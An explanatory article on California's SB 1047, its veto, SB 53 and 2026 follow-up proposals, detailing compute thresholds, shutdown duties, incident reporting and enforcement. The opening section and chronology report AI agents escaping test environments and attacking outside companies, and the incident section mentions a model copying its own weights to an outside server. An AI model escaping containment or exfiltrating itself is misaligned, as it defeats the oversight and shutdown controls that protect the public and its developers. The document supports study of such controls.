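# California's SB 1047, its veto, and the retreat from pre-deployment obligations for frontier AI

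## Points at which a law can act on a frontier model

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan and build a way to shut a model down before they began training it. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The California Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but lets them decide whether to release a model.

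A year after that, Newsom revisited part of what he had vetoed. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other companies over the internet. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had told state agencies to work out how California could require outside evaluations and an emergency "kill switch".

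The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. It is harder to say how much California gave up, because neither bill required developers to get a licence or wait for anyone's permission. The answer depends on how companies build and release a model, and on what a law can require of them as they do so.

### From training to release

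A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the limit of current capability. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model, and software adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs much less. The developer trains the finished model a little further on new data, for instance to make it answer questions politely or refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove those refusals.

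A company usually uses a new model internally before releasing it. Staff test it, write code with it and may let it run as an agent for hours. A law that applies only at release does not cover this period, and the escapes from test environments in 2026 show that a model can do damage outside the company before it is released.

Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can monitor how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter a copy, which the developer cannot recall. A law that relies on the developer to fix mistakes in an open-weight model must therefore apply before release.

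### Why lawmakers count computation

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it pays to train a model. It cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. By the paper's calculation, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Both California bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand of those chips about a year at full speed.

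The case for using compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Some of those abilities, such as automated hacking, are useful to criminals, and people also rely more on capable models, which makes failures more harmful. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute was used without learning a developer's trade secrets, and because training costs rise with compute, a high threshold spares small companies.

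Training compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and a small specialised model may be more dangerous than a large general one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft of SB 1047, reports both complaints from an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition predicted in early 2024 that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. At the time, no publicly known model had crossed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold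 therefore covers more and more models, many of them well behind the frontier.

There is also a dispute over whether fine-tuning and similar late improvements should count toward a model's total training compute. They typically use around 1% of the compute of the main training run, yet they can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would exclude them, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. SB 53 includes them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

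A newer difficulty is that a model can become more capable while it runs, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer spends enough computation at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they point to a real gap in the law. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is in force, does not account for run-time computation, and neither did the American federal threshold of 10^26.

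Lawmakers have looked for alternatives to compute thresholds. The early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold, and the Senate committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Heim and Koessler settle for compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a measure of risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Somebody has to examine the model itself, and laws differ on who should do it.

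### Four kinds of duty

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. A law can act on the company before training, between training and release, or after release.

A law can require the company to get a public agency's approval before training Heron or before releasing it. The agency decides after reviewing the company's plans or test results. The United States approves new medicines this way, and a licence is one form of such approval. The arrangement depends heavily on the agency having staff who can judge Heron, and a slow agency delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

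A standard of conduct sets rules for how the company must behave but lets it decide whether to proceed, without an official's approval. Before training, the law might require a working means of shutting Heron down. Before release, it might require tests of whether Heron can help someone make a biological weapon, and forbid release if the remaining risk is unreasonable. If the company tests carelessly and releases Heron anyway, the attorney general can sue, and a court decides whether a prudent developer would have done the same. The company therefore has to guess beforehand what the court will consider prudent.

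Under a duty of disclosure, the company publishes its safety plan and Heron's test results, and later reports serious incidents to the state. If the tests show that Heron is very good at breaking into computer networks, the company may still release it, provided it describes the results truthfully. Disclosure appeals to legislatures because it gives them evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait too long, and presents SB 53 as a way to learn enough to legislate better.

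Finally, a law can make the company pay for harm. If Heron helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue. This requires no AI statute in California, where the Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful in advance, but a weaker one if the harm would far exceed what it could pay or if victims could not trace the harm to Heron.

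Everything the law requires before Heron's release is a pre-deployment obligation. The company can meet most of these obligations without anyone's approval, for example by writing a plan, building a shutdown mechanism, running tests and publishing the results. Both California bills contain such obligations. SB 1047 relied mainly on requirements for developers' conduct, which a court would eventually judge, and SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

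If the law requires an outside auditor to test a model and bars release when the model fails, the auditor has something close to a power of approval. If the result only has to be reported, the duty is one of disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California on proposals of that November, says the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under that power, a model could run unless the state ordered it to stop, rather than having to wait for the state's approval.

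A law can also target parties other than the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 1047 also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. SB 53 places obligations only on developers.

### Company promises and federal licensing proposals

Some developers had written rules for themselves before California's Legislature took up the subject. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these voluntary frameworks to September 2023. A typical framework names a worrying ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for it. If a model has the ability, the company promises to tighten security and strengthen safeguards, or to hold the model back until it has done so.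 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company could rewrite its framework at any time, and the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for breaking a framework.

The idea of an approval step briefly drew support in Washington in 2023. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* reports that Altman proposed an agency to license the creation of large-scale models and set tests they must pass before release. Heron would have needed approval at both points. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin,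 Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for legislation. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, on conditions that included pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was milder. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but they did not need permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom was still presenting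 California's proposals as a remedy for the lack of federal rules.

### How a California bill becomes law

A California bill starts in either the 40-member Senate or the 80-member Assembly. A committee studies it, hears supporters and opponents, and often amends it before the full house votes. The other house then repeats these steps. According to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, while those that require money or take effect immediately need 27 and 54. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. SB 1047 began in the Senate, so the Senate had the final vote on the version that the Assembly had amended.

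The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and usually has 12 days to act. For bills passed in the last weeks of a two-year session, the California Constitution extends the deadline to 30 September. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. A vetoed bill returns to the house where it started, with the governor's objections. The Legislature then has 60 days to override the veto, which takes two-thirds of the members of each house. *How California Policies Are Made*, from the California Budget & Policy Center, calls overrides "extremely rare", and the Legislature did not override the veto of SB 1047.

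The constitution also bars either house from passing most bills after 31 August of an even-numbered year, and bars any bill from going to the governor after 15 November. Newsom's proposals of 18 November 2026 missed both deadlines. They are left to the Legislature that takes office on 7 December and probably to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session on AI, according to Wolffe (2026) in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

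### Chronology, February 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047. |
| 2 April 2024 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill. |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047 and sends it to the Assembly. |
| May 2024 | Sixteen AI companies agree in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047, and the Senate concurs. |
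| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the federal reporting rule for models above 10^26 operations. |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. |
| 18 March 2025 | The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes a draft report. |
| 17 June 2025 | The expert group publishes its final report. |
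| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| By September 2026 | AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escape test environments and attack outside companies. |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. |
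| 18 September 2026 | Newsom orders state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety rules. |
| 23 September 2026 | Newsom names four experts to advise the agencies. |
| By November 2026 | Illinois has a framework similar to SB 53, according to Ziosi. |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom's administration proposes state safety standards, outside testing and a shutdown power. |
| The same week | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sues OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. |
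| 1 December 2026 | Newsom announces plans for a further executive order, Wolffe reports. |
| 7 December 2026 | The newly elected Legislature is due to take office. |

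## What SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The enrolled text, which went to Newsom, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Had he signed it, the first duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, when 2024's new laws were due to take effect, according to the state chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024).

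To see how the duties would have worked, suppose the imaginary model Heron takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of $150 million.

### Which models and which harms

The bill applies to a model if training it takes more than 10^26 operations and the computation costs more than $100 million. The developer calculates the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own cheap chips would still have to put Heron's training cost at $150 million. If cloud prices fell enough to bring that figure below $100 million, the bill would no longer apply to Heron.

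From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would set the threshold number of operations, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, expected in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then. If so, lowering the operations threshold would cover no additional models, and the agency could in practice only narrow the law.

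Another company that fine-tunes Heron becomes the developer of a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Otherwise it has no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz reads the bill as making the original developer responsible for all smaller fine-tunes, but the text is less clear. Most duties extend to "covered model derivatives", and the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those that used up to 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a fine-tune that cost $1 million. Heron's developer would still have to plan for cheap fine-tuning, because its safety plan must address every kind of later modification.

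Most of the duties concern the risk of a critical harm, which can take several forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime for a person, if the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
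- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It required that the model cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for an advocacy group that supported the bill, gives an example of harm that would still count, in which a model draws on obscure virology papers to help someone assemble a biological weapon. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer on the amended bill, adds that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

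### Before training

Section 22603 contains the developer's main duties, many of which apply before the first training run. Heron's developer must protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that suits the risk, including the risk from expert, well-funded attackers. If security were added only at release, a thief could already have copied the weights during training.

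The developer must also write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol must describe precautions that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked, and include a procedure for testing whether Heron, or a derivative of it, poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements must be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether staff followed them. A list of named exercises with pass marks would probably meet that standard, unlike a promise to "test thoroughly for cyber risks."

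In the protocol, the developer must explain how the tests account for people who later fine-tune Heron, connect it to tools or strip out its safeguards. The developer must also address the possibility that someone uses Heron to modify models or build another covered model in a way that could lead to critical harm. Finally, the developer must describe when it would shut Heron down and how it can amend the protocol.

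Senior staff must be responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors follow the protocol. The company reviews the protocol every year and keeps an unredacted copy for as long as Heron is available, plus five years. It publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the attorney general, who can ask for the full version. The company may redact only what it needs to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. If it makes a material change to the protocol, it has 30 days to publish the new version.

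The bill would have required developers to publish their safety protocols before training a covered model, and Mowshowitz infers that the public would know when companies were training one. That would depend on how specific the protocols were, because the bill contains no separate duty to announce a training run.

The bill would have left the precautions largely up to each company. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) compared the protocols to the voluntary frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI already had. It thought the bill would improve on those frameworks because every covered developer would need one and would have to be honest about it. Anthropic wrote that nothing at the time stopped a company from making misleading statements about its framework or its test results.

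The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to put other appropriate measures in place. A developer that met every specific requirement could therefore still have been in breach if it had ignored an obvious danger.

### What "full shutdown" meant

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controls. Fortune (2024) described the shutdown requirement more broadly, as a "kill switch" that could turn off a company's technology at any time.

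If Heron runs only on its developer's servers, the developer must be able to cut off customers, halt its own agents and stop any further training. If the developer has published the weights, it must be able to stop its own copies, but the *Section-By-Section Summary* states that it has no duty concerning copies that other people run. Some advocates of open-weight models had argued that they could never comply with the shutdown rule. Mowshowitz replies that the bill in effect exempted them from it. He also considers the exemption dangerous, because nobody could switch off an open-weight model in an emergency.

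A stolen copy of Heron would also fall outside the definition. Copies running in a partner's data centre are a harder case, because the Legislature did not define control. A developer that could withdraw Heron under its contract with the partner would probably count as controlling those copies.

The bill would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", but it does not define "promptly" or require drills. A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on Heron, for instance, an abrupt stop might itself cause damage.

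A duty to use the switch could arise indirectly, because the protocol must set out the conditions for a shutdown and the developer must carry out the protocol as written. Suppose Heron's protocol requires a shutdown if the model gains access to outside computers without permission. Executives who kept the model running after that would be breaking the law. But Heron chose that condition, and it could have chosen a weaker one so long as a prudent developer might have done the same.

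The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Calvin notes that the August amendments removed an explicit reference to full shutdown and deletion as remedies. A court could still have ordered a developer to stop running a model, but only if the attorney general sued and persuaded a judge. SB 53 dropped even the requirement that developers have a shutdown switch, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in 2025.

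### Before release or real internal use

The developer must meet further duties before releasing Heron or using it for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. These duties apply even if the developer only wants its own engineers to use Heron to write company software. The exception for training and evaluation covers only Heron itself, so it would probably not cover using Heron to help build its successor. The exception does cover tests of Heron, including dangerous ones, but the security, shutdown and protocol duties still apply during them.

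The developer would have to assess whether Heron is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The enrolled text requires companies only to keep these records, although Mowshowitz writes that they would have to publish their test results. The public would see the redacted protocol and, later, a redacted audit report.

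The developer must also take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, such as filters that stop Heron from helping with a biological weapon. It must also take reasonable care to ensure that people can trace Heron's actions, and any critical harm that results from them, back to the model. The bill does not specify a method, but logs or identifying marks might work if Heron were acting as an agent on other companies' systems.

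The bill would also have barred a developer from releasing Heron, or putting it to real use internally, if there was an unreasonable risk that Heron or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Much of this depends on the meaning of "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law, which does not require a developer to prove that a model is safe. The bill lists factors for a court to consider, none of them decisive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compares with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. If one leading company adopted an expensive safeguard, competitors without it would look careless, but if none did, each could cite the others' practices in its defense.

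The ban as worded may be stricter than a reasonable care standard. It depends on the size and nature of the risk and doesn't mention the developer's efforts, so a company could test Heron conscientiously and still break the law by releasing it. No court ever had to choose between this reading and Mowshowitz's more lenient one, under which a developer with an adequate protocol violates the law only by failing to take reasonable care or by departing from its own procedures.

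The developer itself would first apply the ban by deciding whether Heron's remaining risk was unreasonable. If it thought not, it could release the model that day, without first sending its test results to an official or waiting for a reply. Its first statement of compliance would be due within 30 days after the first release or real use.

| Point in Heron's life | What the developer must do | What the state receives |
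|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, build the shutdown capability, adopt the protocol | Redacted protocol, or the full one on request |
| Before release or real internal use | Assess the model, keep test records, add safeguards, make its actions traceable | Nothing |
| Up to 30 days after first release or real use | Sign a statement of compliance | The statement |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Redacted audit report, or the full one on request |
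| Every year while Heron is in use | Sign a new statement of compliance | The statement |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it | The report |

If Heron's developer first used the model internally on 1 March and released it to customers on 20 March, the attorney general might not receive a statement until 31 March, eleven days after the release.

### After release

The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the statement of compliance, which would make it hard for that person to claim later not to have known about the tests. The statement would describe the critical harms that Heron might reasonably cause and the result of the company's assessment. It would also estimate the risk that the protocol would not be enough even if everyone followed it, and explain how the signing officer had checked compliance.

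From 1 January 2026, the developer would also need an annual audit by an outside firm. The auditor would see unredacted material, report any breaches, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of safety had real authority. A bad report would not force the developer to take Heron off the market. As Anthropic told Newsom, companies had to undergo the audit but did not have to adopt its recommendations.

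Anthropic was still uneasy about the audits. Auditors would have had to check compliance with all of section 22603, including the duties of reasonable care, and the Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for them. Anthropic worried that the state might use this combination to enforce its views on safety before any harm had occurred, though it thought this unlikely. It also thought auditors might neglect the bill's core safety aims if the state implemented the rules badly.

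A developer had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe one had happened. Such an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of these ways:

- a model autonomously does something other than what a user requested;
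- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls suffer a critical failure;
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers would have had to report safety incidents even if no one had been harmed. A model disobeying an instruction and deleting a file would not normally have counted, because that would not make a catastrophe more likely, but a model copying its own weights to an outside server very likely would have. The duty would also have covered incidents during internal testing, before any release. But developers would not have had to report incidents that affected only copies outside their control, which left a large gap for open-weight models.

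Anthropic considered the deadline too short. Mowshowitz defended it as the usual period for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

The bill would also have barred developers from preventing employees from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner that the company was breaking section 22603, or retaliating against them for doing so. The same protection would have applied when an employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have been protected too. Companies would have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update the person who complained at least once a month. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic called these protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse.

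### Data centres and the Board of Frontier Models

The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and its means of payment, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to record the internet addresses the customer logged in from, and keep its compliance records for seven years so that the attorney general could request them.

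The data centre's operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any of its resources that a customer was using to train or run models. If Heron's developer could not or would not stop the model, the operator might have been able to, although the bill did not specify when it should.

These duties would have applied only to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, the combined rated speed of roughly 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Training Heron at that speed would take about 35 days. A developer could also train it in about a year on 30,000 A100s, a cluster far too small for the duties to apply. The developer would still have had to comply with the rest of the bill, including the annual outside audit, but the data centre's operator would not have had to check who the developer was or what it meant to train.

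The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

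SB 1047 would have required the agency to update the compute thresholds, set binding rules for auditors and issue safety guidance for developers by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. These measures would have taken effect only with the board's approval. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it would not have been binding. Ignoring it might still have made it harder for them to show reasonable care in court.

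The board would have had no say over individual models. It would not have received Heron's test results or voted on the model's release. Separately from safety enforcement, the agency would have convened a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the Legislature provided the money.

### What the attorney general could do

The bill would have created no new crimes. It would have been enforced mainly by the attorney general, who could have brought civil lawsuits seeking fines, damages, legal costs and court orders, with different conditions for different remedies.

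A developer would have faced the largest fines if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, a court could have imposed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for each later violation, up to 30%. Heron's developer would have faced at most $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each later one. These fines would apparently have been available only from 1 January 2026, a year after the first duties would have begun.

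The California Legislature set the bar for a fine below critical harm, although Mowshowitz writes in his short summary that a fine requires one. If Heron's developer neglected security and a rival stole the weights, the attorney general could ask for $15 million because the violation led to a theft, even if nobody died and no power station shut down. The attorney general could not obtain this fine if the developer failed to hire an auditor and the failure had no consequences.

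A $15 million fine is 3% of the $500 million in damage that counts as a critical harm under the bill, so the fine alone looks like a weak deterrent against catastrophe. The attorney general could also seek monetary damages, which the bill does not cap, and punitive damages. Victims would keep any existing rights to sue. A developer could not use its terms of service to shift liability to its customers, and if it had set up subsidiaries to avoid paying, a court could hold both the developer and the subsidiaries responsible.

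Data centre operators and auditors would have faced smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. The Legislature seems to have made a mistake in the clause on fines for auditors, which cites the paragraph about publishing audit reports instead of the next paragraph, which bans lying in them.

### Could a court have stopped a release in advance?

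The remedies also included "injunctive or declaratory relief". An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a declaration is a ruling on what the law requires. Unlike the largest fines, neither required that harm had occurred or was imminent. If the attorney general believed Heron posed an unreasonable risk and learned that its developer planned to release it on Friday, could a judge forbid the release?

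Anthropic told Newsom that the attorney general kept broad authority to enforce the whole bill by injunction, including before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". The bill's text supports Anthropic's reading of the attorney general's authority. It would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction for a violation.

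California case law also supports this reading. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, Chief Justice Bird (1983) wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court about a county that sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until trial. The county wanted to stop a company from dumping hazardous waste that its permit did not cover, relying on an ordinance that expressly provided for injunctions. The court held that a public authority in that position must show a reasonable probability of winning at trial. The judge then presumes that the harm to the public would outweigh the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh the actual harms on each side.

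The waste company stood to lose a lot of revenue, but the court did not consider that loss grave or irreparable, partly because the company could keep processing the waste it had permission for. Heron's developer might have a better argument, because it could lose the entire market for the model if release were banned, and a competitor might take that market before the trial.

Supporters of the bill expected injunctions to be rare. Calvin wrote that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". Mowshowitz also called it a high bar. On this narrower reading, the bill would have given the attorney general an ordinary legal remedy, and suspicion about a new model would not have been enough to obtain it.

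There is case law for this as well. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a state appeals court held that an injunction cannot rest on fears about what may happen. There must be evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant intends to do the prohibited thing. Justice Work (1999), in *Scripps Health v. Marin*, applied a similar limit to a statute on workplace violence. The statute said that an injunction "shall issue" once a judge found that violence had occurred, but the appeals court still required a reasonable probability of future harm. A public authority was not the plaintiff in either case, so neither displaces the presumption in *IT Corp.*

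The two readings differ mainly over how much evidence the attorney general would need to use the power, and less over whether it existed. Injunctions are meant to prevent future harm, so a judge could grant one before Heron hurt anyone. If the developer had announced a release date, its intention would be plain. The dispute would be over whether the release was a violation, which would depend on whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general would have to show that it probably was, while the company's experts argued that it was not.

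The attorney general could much more easily prove that Heron's developer had published no protocol or had skipped the assessment, because the judge would not need to estimate the chance of a biological attack. The attorney general could then ask for an order barring release until the company complied. Injunctions would probably have been most useful in cases like this.

The attorney general would also have to learn what the tests had found early enough for an injunction to be effective. Before release, the state would have the redacted protocol and could ask for the full version, but the bill gave it no right to see the test results on request. A whistleblower or an incident report might reveal the results. Otherwise, the attorney general might learn them only from the statement of compliance, up to 30 days after release. If the developer had published Heron's weights by then, an injunction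 could not retrieve them.

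## The opposition to SB 1047 and the amendments it won

Newsom received the twelfth version of SB 1047. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists all twelve, from Wiener's draft, introduced on 7 February 2024, to the enrolled text of 3 September. In those seven months the Legislature dropped plans for a new regulatory agency, the threat of prosecution for perjury, and the largest fines for violations that had endangered nobody. It made these changes largely to satisfy technology companies and investors, most of whom continued to oppose the bill.

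### The February draft

The draft that first went to the California Senate Judiciary Committee was stricter and more complicated than the enrolled bill. Before training Heron, its developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that Heron would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill many people with a biological weapon, even after other people had modified it. The developer could make the determination if, for example, it expected Heron to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one. It would then send a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, and most of the bill's other duties would not apply to Heron.

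A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model, build a shutdown capability and write a safety and security protocol before training. It also had to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practice and guidance published by the Frontier Model Division. If there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm, the developer could not begin training. In that case, the enrolled bill banned only release and internal use beyond training and evaluation.

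The division would have written detailed safety requirements, accredited private certifiers, charged developers fees and advised the attorney general on violations. It would also have described which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. But it would have had no power to reject a developer's determination. Heron's developer could submit its certificate and start training, and a court might find much later that the determination had been unreasonable.

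Even the strictest draft had no approval step, as Wiener often pointed out. In an 11 August reply to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, Wiener (2024) contrasted his bill with the licensing that Sam Altman had recommended to Congress, which Wiener called "overly invasive".

### The opponents

Trade associations objected first. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the early drafts. In a letter of 8 May, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), industry groups told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. They also complained that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training, although the Legislature had replaced that term three weeks earlier.

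Investors joined the opposition in early summer. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote an open letter that over 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own. Wiener complained that the two firms were also spreading false claims through podcasts, social media posts and a website. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024) in July. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out the fullest legal case against the bill in a fourteen-page letter of 2 August. The firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open-weight models.

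Meta and Google wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta's letter, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, focused on open-source models, safety standards that did not yet exist and the danger of fragmented regulation. OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition to the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly's final vote. Earlier that month, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research.

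The most unusual opposition came from Democrats in Congress. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or keep their models out of California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "ill informed".

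These statements reinforced one another. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the opposition's campaign, points out that Pelosi relied on Li and the House members, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. A politician in Sacramento could easily have mistaken these statements for several independent reviews of the bill's text.

### The supporters

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Labor organisations and some technology companies also supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, endorsed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, said in late August that California should probably pass it.

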